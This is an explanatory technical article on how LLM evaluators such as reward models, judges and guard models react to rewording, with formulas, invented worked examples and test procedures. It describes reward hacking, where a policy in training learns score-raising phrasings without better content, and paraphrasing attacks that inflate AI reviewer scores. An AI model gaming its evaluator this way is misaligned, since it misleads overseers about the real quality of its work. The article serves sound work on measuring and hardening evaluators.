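# Paraphrase sensitivity in LLM evaluators and reward hacking by rewording

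## What evaluators score, and how wording can earn reward

Language models produce far more text than people have time to grade, so developers grade it with evaluators, which are models that score or compare texts. Developers use the scores to rank finished systems and as the reward in training, where they adjust a language model so that its answers score higher. Both uses assume that the score reflects the substance of an answer.

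A paraphrase has the same meaning as the original text but different wording. An evaluator's paraphrase sensitivity is how much its score or verdict changes when only the wording changes. These changes are a source of error when the evaluator is used to rank systems. They can do more harm in training, because a model that gets a higher score for a certain phrasing will learn to use it whether or not its answers improve.

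### Four kinds of evaluator

A reward model scores the quality of a response with a single number, and it usually learns to do so from records of which of two responses people preferred. It is typically a language model with a small added layer that turns the model's final internal state into the score, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. An LLM judge is a general language model with no added layer, prompted to grade a response or choose between two. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) treats reward models and LLM judges as approximations of the same hidden quantity, the human sense of how good an answer is.

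Judges often work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes as its reference a set-up in which the judge reads the question, the response and one criterion, and answers True or False. The weights of the satisfied criteria add up to a reward.

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, and those scores must then be combined into one. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) uses the last step's score for Skywork models and the lowest step's score for Qwen models. Under the lowest-score rule, better phrasing raises the overall score only if it raises the score of the weakest step. Safety classifiers, also known as guard models, label a text safe or unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that these labels were significantly sensitive to paraphrase in every guard model it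 tested.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, define an evaluator's two uses as functions. In training, the evaluator scores one response, and that score drives the updates. In measurement, it picks one of two responses, and the picks add up to a win rate between models. The choice of evaluator also affects the models trained against it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and science questions with five different judges, and changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the resulting scores.

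### How a reward model learns from pairs

An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, and marks one as better. Call the chosen response a and the rejected one b. The standard method assumes a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, a) is the number that the reward model gives to a as a response to x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of the Bradley-Terry loss:

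loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score the same (σ = 0.5), 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

The formula does not represent why a won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes many problems to this omission. If many winning responses are polite or detailed, the model may give those traits more weight everywhere, including on mathematics problems, where the score should depend on correctness.

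Real preference data contain such regularities. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. A reward model whose only input was whether a response used a list would minimize its loss by giving lists a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. The same calculation for jargon gives 0.18.

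Part of that bonus may be fair, since a list can be easier to read and people who write lists may also write better answers. To isolate the effect of each feature, the same researchers rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared human choices with those of a reward model. Across five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's choices, so the model tended to favor features that people mildly disliked. Two of the five, vagueness and flattery of the user, change an answer's content as well as its wording, so the averages do not measure wording alone.

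Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preferences, however many comparisons are collected, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can look just like one that contributes to it. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) note in *reWordBench* that preference sets are small because human judgment is expensive, which makes it easy to overfit to accidental features of style.

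### Three texts open to rewording

An LLM judge reads its instructions, the question and the answer, while a reward model reads only the question and the answer. Whoever runs the evaluation writes the instructions, a user writes the question, and the model in training writes the answer. Rewording the instructions or the question therefore tests whether a measurement would hold under another, equally reasonable phrasing. Rewording the answer is directly relevant to what training can exploit, because the answer is the only text the model in training controls.

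Wu and colleagues give a short example, in which the question asks for two animals and the better answer supplies exactly two.

| Text | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Name two animal species that live in the ocean. | Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea. |
| Better answer | Dolphin and shark. | Shark and dolphin. |
| Worse answer | Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins. | The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins. |

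The worse answer names three animals in either wording, so the verdict should stay the same. (The paraphrase does drop the word "common", as rewording rarely preserves meaning perfectly.) Ideally, the scores would barely change either. Wu and colleagues mainly check the ranking of the two answers, because a transformed text can be slightly worse in style and deserve a slightly lower score. Leading reward models often fail even this easier check. The flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes after rewording.

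A flip rate needs a baseline, because an LLM judge samples its output and may return different verdicts on exactly the same input. Self-agreement is how often the judge gives the same verdict when the input is repeated. Zhang and colleagues measure it by calling the judge five times on each item and averaging the agreement over the ten possible pairs of calls. If two calls on identical text disagree 8 percent of the time, a flip rate of 9 percent after paraphrasing is barely evidence of sensitivity to wording.

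### How selection and training use a score

The policy is the language model that writes the responses an evaluator scores. The scores can be used to train the policy or to select among its responses. In best-of-n, a simple form of selection that leaves the policy unchanged, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

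Reinforcement learning changes the policy. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. With one score per answer it runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, 64 of them in the original work.
2. The evaluator scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
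4. It makes the tokens (word fragments) of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, with a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the policy.

Every token in an answer receives the same normalised reward, regardless of how much it contributed to the score, so a well-phrased opening sentence gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

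Zhang and colleagues found that judges rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced better policies than True/False judges in 10 of 16 comparisons, although their verdicts were not consistently more accurate. The ratings produced fewer ties, which may explain the result, since GRPO learns from differences within a group and ties provide no training signal. A finer scale presumably also allows small effects of wording to change the score when a True/False verdict would stay the same.

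Reward hacking means raising an imperfect evaluator's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) consider exploiting surface traits such as length, politeness and formatting to be its most common form. They also cite a narrower definition from Joar Skalse and colleagues, which requires true quality to fall. A policy that raises its score only by rewording its answers, without changing their content, meets only the broader definition.

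The standard reference on over-optimising a learned reward is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They trained small reward models on labels from a larger one that stood in for human judges. As best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning raised the small model's score, the larger model's score rose at first and later fell.

The larger model served there as a gold evaluator, a more trusted measure of quality that is hidden from the policy and used to check whether the policy has earned its reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to this account. In its analysis, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the Kullback-Leibler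 (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Increasing K well past log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

### Content, wording and noise

A simple model keeps the sources of a score apart:

score = content + wording + noise

An evaluator's score can be split into content, wording and noise. Content is the credit an answer deserves for what it says. Wording is what the evaluator adds or subtracts for how the answer says it. Noise is the variation in score when the evaluator scores the same text more than once. The split is a simplification, because clear wording helps readers and deserves some credit, and the split has to count that credit as content.

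Suppose, with invented numbers, that a GRPO group contains four equally good answers to a question, each earning 5.0 points for content. Two use plain words, and two make the same points in a formal register, for which the evaluator adds 0.4. Without noise, the scores are 5.0, 5.0, 5.4 and 5.4. The average is 5.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the formal answers get a normalised reward of +1 and the plain ones −1. A bonus of 0.04 would have given the same rewards. When content is tied, dividing by the standard deviation gives a small but consistent wording bonus as much effect on the normalised reward as a large one. Noise weakens this effect because it also contributes to the standard deviation.

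Repeated training compounds the difference. Lamparth and colleagues restate the known result that, if training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the final policy gives each answer its original probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If β = 0.1 and the policy starts out formal in one answer out of ten, the bonus multiplies the odds of a formal answer by e^4, about 55, and the policy ends up formal 86 percent of the time. The average score rises from 5.04 to 5.34, although the content is still worth 5.0. GRPO's rescaling would change these figures but not the direction of the shift. The whole rise is wording gain, the part of a rise in reward that disappears when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning.

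The share of a score gain that comes from wording depends on how much the candidate answers differ in content. Gao and colleagues analyse a toy case in which the score is true quality plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, the expected share of true quality in any score advantage is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the score. If wording is the error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across the candidates, and content has a standard deviation of 1.0, then content accounts for 80 percent of an advantage on average. Once the policy has improved and its answers are similar in substance, with a standard deviation of 0.2, that share drops to 14 percent. In this model, an evaluator whose sensitivity to wording stays the same becomes a worse guide to quality as training goes on.

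### Random and optimised rewording

Testing an evaluator on random paraphrases, written without looking at the score, measures how much its verdict changes on average under ordinary rewording. It doesn't measure whether an optimiser can find wordings that raise the score, which depends on the most favourable wordings the policy can reach, however rare they are.

In the invented example, a bonus of 0.4 for formal wording never reverses the verdict when the better answer leads by a full point on content. The flip rate in those comparisons is therefore zero, but the policy still learns to write formally.

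Rare phrasings widen the gap between the average effect measured in a test and the effect that training can exploit. Suppose a phrasing appears in one of every 1,000 rewordings and earns three extra points. A test with 10,000 random paraphrases would include it about ten times, raising the average score by only 0.003 points. At the same frequency, a training run that samples 64 answers to each of 1,000 questions would produce the phrasing about 64 times and would tend to reinforce it each time.

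Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing moved most rewards by less than 0.1 in two families of process reward models, yet policies trained against the same models earned near-perfect rewards with accuracy below 4 percent. Wu and colleagues did not aim their rewordings at any particular model, and they expected learned and targeted rewordings to do more damage. Lamparth and colleagues give the general reason, which is that an audit measures an evaluator on a fixed set of texts, whereas training leads the policy to produce its own, and the evaluator can rely on a feature to a different extent in each.

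An evaluator whose scores change under random paraphrase does not necessarily let a policy gain reward by adopting one style. If a formal register raises the score by 0.4 on one question and lowers it by 0.4 on the next, the flip rate may be high, but a general habit of formality earns nothing on average. Best-of-n can still raise scores, because it picks the highest-scoring wording separately for each question. A policy in training would have to learn which register scores higher on which questions, which is harder than learning one habit.

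## Making paraphrases and checking that the meaning is unchanged

If an evaluator's score changes after a rewording, either the evaluator responded to the wording or the rewording changed the meaning. Only the first is a fault in the evaluator. Suppose a test rewords each answer once, and 5 percent of the rewordings change the content enough to reverse the correct verdict. A perfect evaluator would still show a flip rate of 5 percent.

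### Ways to produce a paraphrase

Researchers usually make paraphrases by asking a language model to reword the text, and how far the result strays from the original depends largely on the instruction. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, which compares two designs of reward model, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 to keep the meaning while reusing as few of the original words as possible. The milder instruction in *Guarding the Meaning* was to keep the meaning and tone. A paraphrase that shares few words with the original is a harder test because the evaluator can't rely on familiar phrases, but the paraphraser is also more likely to use looser synonyms.

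A language model's paraphrases also carry its own style. For *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword exam questions, then tested other models on them. Most models lost little accuracy, and Llama 3.1 70B gained about two points when it saw no worked examples. The models may cope well with paraphrase, but the researchers also suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language, or that models may do better on text that a model wrote. The same problem affects tests of evaluators, because a model's paraphrase of a human answer changes the author as well as the wording. One control is to have the model reword the answer twice and compare the two rewordings with each other.

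Back-translation paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. Wu and colleagues translated English text into Spanish and back five times, using open translation models. The method usually keeps the gist and the order of ideas, but it can distort idioms, technical terms and tone, and errors can accumulate with each round.

Replacing a few synonyms leaves the sentence structure alone, so a tester can trace a change in score to particular words. But near-synonyms can differ in strength. For example, saying a drug "prevents" infections is a stronger claim than saying it "reduces" them. Controlled syntactic edits, such as switching between active and passive or moving a clause, keep most of the vocabulary but can shift emphasis or change what a word applies to. For example, "Only the adults received the drug" means something different from "The adults received only the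 drug", even though both use the same words.

People can also write the paraphrases themselves, but that doesn't settle what counts as a paraphrase. The hand-written, hand-checked refusals in *Guarding the Meaning* include both "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" and "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that," though only the second tells the user that the request is being declined.

### Filters for similarity and fluency

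The cheapest check compares embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the two point the same way. Wu and colleagues required at least 0.7 for back-translations and tried again, up to ten times, when a text fell short. Other studies use BERTScore, which matches the two texts word by word. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, set a floor of 0.85 on that measure when searching for higher-scoring rewordings of paper abstracts, as did *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026). Each measure has its own scale, so 0.85 on one is not necessarily stricter than 0.7 on another.

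High similarity between the embeddings of two sentences does not prove that they mean the same thing. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had two language models edit 400 scientific findings to sound more certain or less certain, changing as little else as possible. The typical edit took two words to raise certainty and three or four to lower it. In one case, "suggested" became "strongly support". The median cosine similarity between original and edited sentences was still close to 1, because an embedding summarises the whole sentence and nearly all of the sentence was the same.

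A similarity threshold also rejects valid paraphrases that share little vocabulary with the original. The remaining paraphrases are the ones that change the wording least, so the evaluator looks more stable than it is.

The next filter, a cap on perplexity, checks whether the text reads naturally. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

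N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Kaneko and *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* both allow a paraphrase at most 1.2 times the perplexity of the original, so if the original has a perplexity of 20, the paraphrase can have at most 24. This limit removes garbled rewordings, which might deserve a lower score, but it doesn't detect changes in meaning, because "The drug prevents infection" can be as fluent as "The drug may prevent infection".

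### Checking equivalence with a second model

A second language model can check whether a paraphrase means the same as the original. Razin and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for this, and it flagged 9 of 400 paraphrased responses (2.25 percent). They also read 40 paraphrases themselves and found 39 valid. The invalid one answered a prompt that had a single correct response, such as the name of a particular country, which can't be reworded and stay correct. Short factual answers therefore need to be handled separately or excluded.

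These results are good, but one failure in 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13 percent (the top of a 95 percent confidence interval). In addition, GPT-5 mini judged only whether the responses had "similar meaning", which is a looser standard than having the same meaning.

Even a small share of bad paraphrases can account for many of the flips. If an evaluator reversed its verdict on 40 of those 400 responses, and those 40 included all 9 flagged ones, the paraphraser would have caused nearly a quarter of the apparent errors.

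*Guarding the Meaning* shows what can happen with a weaker checker. It used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write the paraphrases and to filter them. The test was a standard set of 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and pairs rated at least 4 out of 5 counted as equivalent. Only 64 percent of the pairs the model accepted were equivalent, and it accepted 57 percent of the equivalent pairs. Keeping only its most confident answers raised the 64 percent to 92 percent, but then it accepted just 22 of 338 equivalent pairs.

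The 64 percent figure probably exaggerates the contamination in practice. Three quarters of the benchmark's pairs were not equivalent, and the filter let through about a tenth of those. If nine in ten candidate paraphrases were good, the same error rates would leave only about 2 percent bad ones in the final set. However, a paraphraser's mistakes are mostly near misses, which are harder to catch than sentences on different subjects, and a model that checks its own paraphrases may well miss the kind of error it made in writing them. One paraphrase listed in the study turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets authorised people in. A guard model's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 with this rewording, and the change in meaning may justify at least some of that rise.

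Stronger checkers still disagree with people on difficult material. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared an LLM judge of equivalence with two human annotators on 150 examples. One annotator agreed with 82 percent of the pairs the judge accepted, and the other with 89 percent. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the judge's agreement with each of them was similar (0.68 and 0.64). At this level of agreement, much of the remaining error comes from people differing on what "the same meaning" is.

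A stricter pipeline combines several checks. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) kept a paraphrase only when every LLM judge accepted it, and added a filter based on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Such a filter is most useful when it tests whether the original and the paraphrase each follow from the other. "X causes Y" implies "X may cause Y", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a filter that only tests whether the original follows from the paraphrase could accept a paraphrase that drops "may".

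Strict filtering by models can make a test easier for models, as *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports for grammar tests built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. The filter may discard items that models tend to get wrong. In a test of an evaluator, those could include valid paraphrases that the evaluator would have misjudged, particularly if the filter and the evaluator come from the same model family.

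### Human review

Human reviewers need a definition of unchanged meaning that they can apply. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) told annotators to accept a reworded question only if it did not "add, remove, or change key entities, relations, conditions", or change what the answer had to supply. At least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs, and the majority decided.

Romanou and colleagues had three experts rate paraphrases from 1 to 5, and made about 5 percent of the items deliberately poor to check whether the experts used the whole scale. About 98 percent of the ratings were 4 or 5, and the experts gave exactly the same rating 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, also graded them. It matched the rounded human average 83 percent of the time, but the rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was only 0.45, so it was better at judging whether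 a paraphrase was acceptable than which of two was closer to the original. Reviewers can also check reworded instructions. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether each pair of judge prompts set the same task.

Reported agreement rates don't all measure the same thing. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators divided 1,072 pairs among themselves and agreed with the automatic filter on 96.9 to 98.0 percent of them, depending on the benchmark. These figures don't show how often two people would agree with each other. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports more than 92 percent agreement on about 1,250 pairs. The two papers may not be independent evidence, because their pair counts are identical for three of the second paper's four datasets.

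A tester with little time for human review should spend much of it on the paraphrases that changed the verdict, since those are more likely to have changed the meaning too. The reviewers should not see the scores, and a random sample of the other paraphrases should be mixed in, so that the tester can measure how often reviewers reject paraphrases that did not change the verdict.

### How rewriting makes claims firmer

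Belem and colleagues measured how often paraphrasing changes how certain a claim sounds, a change of meaning that ordinary checks miss. They took 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, and had five language models rewrite them. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each original with its rewrite, without being told which was which, and rated on a five-point scale which text expressed more certainty. It compared each pair in both orders, and contradictory answers counted as a tie. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty rose or fell.

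| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced on science, and in radiology Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4 percent of paraphrased radiology sentences, only slightly fewer than Haiku.

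Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in radiology. Haiku had raised the certainty of 20 percent of sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five, with each paraphrase made from the previous one. In science, most of the change came in the first round. Any procedure that repeatedly rewords its own output risks raising certainty in the same way.

These percentages include slight shifts, so they are not failure rates in the same sense as Razin and colleagues' 1 in 40. People also judge certainty inconsistently. Agreement among the 129 annotators in the validation study was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments correlated better with the average human judgment than a typical annotator's did (0.47 against 0.34). The two studies' results probably differ because they asked different questions as well as using different texts.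 A reader can judge two passages similar in meaning and still notice, when asked, that one is more confident.

An example from the radiology set shows how a hedge lost in paraphrasing could be mistaken for evaluator error. The original sentence was "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size", meaning that the heart seems to be at the upper end of the normal range. The paraphrase was "The heart is a normal size." Suppose an evaluator scores how faithfully an answer conveys the scan, and gives the original 9 out of 10 and the paraphrase 6. A sensitivity test would count the difference as paraphrase sensitivity, but the evaluator would be right to give the paraphrase a lower score, because it leaves out both the doubt and the borderline reading. Averaging over many paraphrases won't remove this error from the test results, because most of the shifts are in the same direction.

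Better instructions help only partly. On paraphrased science sentences, telling the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and preserve certainty cut the average rate of changes from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. Explicitly asking them to preserve certainty balanced the increases and decreases in certainty, but many individual sentences still changed. For hedged material, a tester can ask a second model whether the certainty changed, and report the flip rate with and without the pairs where it did.

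### When an evaluator should give the same score

Even a perfect paraphrase may deserve a different score, because clear wording merits some credit and tone matters in some answers, such as a reply to someone who is grieving. Researchers therefore use different standards for what should stay the same after paraphrasing. In the table, a and b are two answers to the question x, and a′ and b′ are their paraphrases.

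| Standard | What should hold | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | r(x, a) ≈ r(x, a′) | Scores meant to measure content alone |
| Equal ranking | a beats b exactly when a′ beats b′ | Open-ended answers, where style counts |
| Equal correctness verdicts | a and a′ get the same label | Mathematics, factual questions, content criteria in a rubric |

Requiring a paraphrase to receive the same score as the original is the strictest standard and the closest to what matters in training, where the size of a score can affect the update. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations barely reduced ranking accuracy but changed the rewards drastically. They still test mainly rankings, to allow for small differences in style such as added quotation marks.

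That allowance is harder to justify when the score is supposed to ignore presentation. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that an AI reviewer rated rephrased abstracts higher for soundness, contribution, and presentation. The abstracts from its rewriting attack were slightly less fluent than the originals, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is a poor measure of clarity, but a paper's soundness should not depend on how its abstract is phrased, even if the new phrasing is clearer. When the score is meant to reflect clarity, people can rate how clear both versions are, and the tester can then require the evaluator to give equal scores to pairs rated equally clear.

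Equal ranking handles style by rewording both answers, assuming that any change in style affects both equally. But a paraphraser may improve a clumsy answer more than a polished one. If two answers have the same content and one ranks higher because it is clearer, rewording both may remove that difference.

The larger weakness of rewording both answers, when judging an evaluator for use in training, is that a bonus given to both cancels out. Suppose again that formal wording earns an invented bonus of 0.4, and that two plain answers score 5.0 and 4.8. Rewording both formally raises them to 5.4 and 5.2, which keeps the ranking, but rewording only the weaker one raises it to 5.2, above the other's 5.0. A policy in training can make this one-sided change. The tester should therefore also reword one answer at a time, using pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, so that no reasonable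 credit for style could reverse the order.

Razin and colleagues reworded both responses in each pair and measured accuracy, which is how often the reward model scored the better response higher. This is a looser measure than checking whether each pair keeps its ranking. If 10 of 100 pairs go from right to wrong and another 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged even though the ranking flipped in 20 percent of pairs.

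When correctness doesn't depend on the evaluator's taste, a suitable test of equivalence is whether both wordings would get the same correctness verdict. Romanou and colleagues count a reworded question as equivalent if it has the same correct answer and keeps all the necessary information, even if its style changes. Under the same standard, an answer can sometimes change in certainty and still count as equivalent. For example, "The heart is a normal size" may still be a correct answer to whether the heart is enlarged, though it would fail a criterion about reporting uncertainty.

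*Guarding the Meaning* applies the same standard to safety labels, where it is harder to defend because tone can be part of the harm. In one of its pairs, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" is reworded as "They should go back to their own country," and a guard model's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The second sentence is a familiar xenophobic taunt, so a classifier that scores it differently from the bureaucratic version is not obviously wrong.

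Labels also hide score changes that don't cross the threshold. If a safety score falls from 0.98 to 0.55, the label stays "safe", but a policy trained on the score would still get more reward for the first wording. Anyone choosing an evaluator for training should therefore look at the scores themselves, even if the task requires only correctness.

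## Testing whether scores change when the answer is reworded

A test of an evaluator's sensitivity to wording needs a set of questions with answers, at least one checked paraphrase of each answer, and enough calls to the evaluator to tell an effect of wording from noise. It runs as follows:

1. Score each original answer several times, for example five, without changing anything, to measure the evaluator's self-agreement.
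2. Score each paraphrase the same number of times, with the same instructions and settings.
3. Calculate how far the scores moved, how often the verdict flipped and, for pairs of answers, how much ranking accuracy fell.
4. Compare the flip rate with the disagreement between repeated calls on the same text.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for each figure.
6. Score versions of the same answers whose meaning has changed, to check that the score changes when it should.

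A reward model that outputs a number computes it without sampling, so its scores for the same text should be almost identical each time. Two calls are enough to confirm this, but LLM judges need the full procedure.

### Measures of instability

Let r(x, a) be the score of answer a to question x, averaged over the repeated calls. Let a′ be the paraphrase and N the number of answers. The score shift has two versions:

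mean signed shift = (1/N) Σ [ r(x, a′) − r(x, a) ]

mean absolute shift = (1/N) Σ | r(x, a′) − r(x, a) |

Score increases and decreases cancel out in the signed shift but not in the absolute shift, so the signed shift better indicates how much a policy could gain by always using the paraphraser's style. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models that select among responses to different prompts, reports both shifts for three rewordings of each prompt.

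Noise inflates the absolute shift, because two averages of noisy scores differ even when the text is the same. Scoring the original answer again with a second set of calls shows how much of the shift comes from noise. Reward models also use different scales, so researchers comparing them should divide each shift by the standard deviation of that model's scores. Razin and colleagues scaled the gaps between their models' scores this way.

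For verdicts such as pass and fail, the flip rate F is the share of cases in which a call on the original and a call on the paraphrase disagree. Let D be the same share for two calls on one text, which is 1 minus self-agreement. The part of the flip rate that noise does not explain is then

excess flip rate = F − ½ (D for the original + D for the paraphrase)

If the evaluator gives verdict k to the original with probability pₖ and to the paraphrase with probability qₖ, two calls on the original agree with probability Σ pₖ², two calls on the paraphrase with probability Σ qₖ², and one call on each with probability Σ pₖqₖ. The excess for that answer therefore works out as

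½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

which is zero when wording has no effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) estimates the same expression, with the opposite sign, for reworded judge instructions.

Both the original and the paraphrase need repeated calls, because the judge may be less consistent on one than on the other. Suppose a judge passes the original 50 percent of the time and the paraphrase 90 percent of the time. A call on the original and a call on the paraphrase will disagree 50 percent of the time, but so will two calls on the original. Subtracting only the original's disagreement rate would therefore give an effect of zero, even though the rewording raised the pass rate by 40 percentage points. Two calls on the paraphrase disagree 18 percent of the time, so the full formula, which subtracts the average of the two rates, gives 16 percentage points.

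With two verdicts, the excess equals the square of the change in probability, which makes small effects look even smaller. A paraphrase that lowers the chance of a pass from 70 to 50 percent produces an excess of only 4 percent. Reports should therefore give the change in the pass rate alongside the excess. This change is the signed shift with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0.

When the test uses pairs, with a better answer a and a worse answer b, the third measure is

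ranking accuracy = share of pairs in which r(x, a) > r(x, b), counting a tie as half

accuracy loss = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the paraphrases

If there are no ties, and L pairs go from right to wrong while G go from wrong to right, then for N pairs

accuracy loss = (L − G)/N

flip rate = (L + G)/N

standard error of the loss = √( L + G − (L − G)²/N ) / N

The flip rate is always at least as large as the accuracy loss, so a published loss sets a minimum for the unpublished flip rate. Suppose that after rewording, an evaluator's verdicts change from right to wrong on 20 of 200 pairs and from wrong to right on 8. The flip rate is 14 percent and the accuracy loss is 6 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 11 points. With 200 pairs, a 6-point loss is barely distinguishable from no loss.

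For the other measures, the tester can randomly draw questions with replacement to make a sample the same size as the test set, then recalculate the measure. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. Each draw should keep all the paraphrases and repeated calls for a question together. An answer that is borderline in one wording is likely to be borderline in the others, so five paraphrases each of 200 answers are not 1,000 independent tests.

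### An example in which most flips are noise

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge marks 200 answers as pass or fail, each in its original wording and as a paraphrase. On 160 of them, it returns the same verdict on every call, regardless of wording. On 30 borderline answers, it passes each wording half the time, so wording has no effect, but two calls on the same answer disagree half the time. On the remaining 10, it always passes the original and fails the paraphrase.

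| Answers | Number | Expected flips after paraphrasing | Expected disagreements between two calls on the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Sensitive to wording | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 25 (12.5%) | 15 (7.5%) |

The disagreement column is the same whether both calls are on the original or both are on the paraphrase.

A tester who called the judge once on each text would see about 25 flips and might report a sensitivity of 12.5 percent. Subtracting the 7.5 percent caused by noise leaves 5 percent, which is the 10 answers whose verdict depends on wording. With five calls per text, the 95 percent interval around that 5 percent would run from about 2 to 8 percent.

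Taking the majority of five verdicts would not fix this, because if the judge is equally likely to pass or fail an answer, so is the majority. A majority vote does help when the judge usually gives the same verdict. If a judge passes an answer 90 percent of the time, two single verdicts disagree 18 percent of the time, but two majorities of five disagree less than 2 percent of the time.

Noise on this scale occurs in practice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same pairs of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. With nothing changed, their preferences flipped 13.6 percent of the time on average. The rate was above 20 percent on 28 percent of the tasks and reached 56 percent on one.

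Much of the noise depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its words. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute never set the judge's temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Answers near the pass mark then flipped between pass and fail across identical runs. Earlier studies reviewed by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. Tamba and Yagubyan both found that some noise remains even at temperature 0. The baseline should be measured at the settings the evaluator will use, since a judge's noise at temperature 0 is a poor guide to its noise at temperature 1.

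### What reWordBench found in ten reward models

The broadest test of reward models so far is reWordBench. Wu and colleagues built it from RewardBench, a standard set of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven give each response a numerical score, and three are language models that read both responses and pick one.

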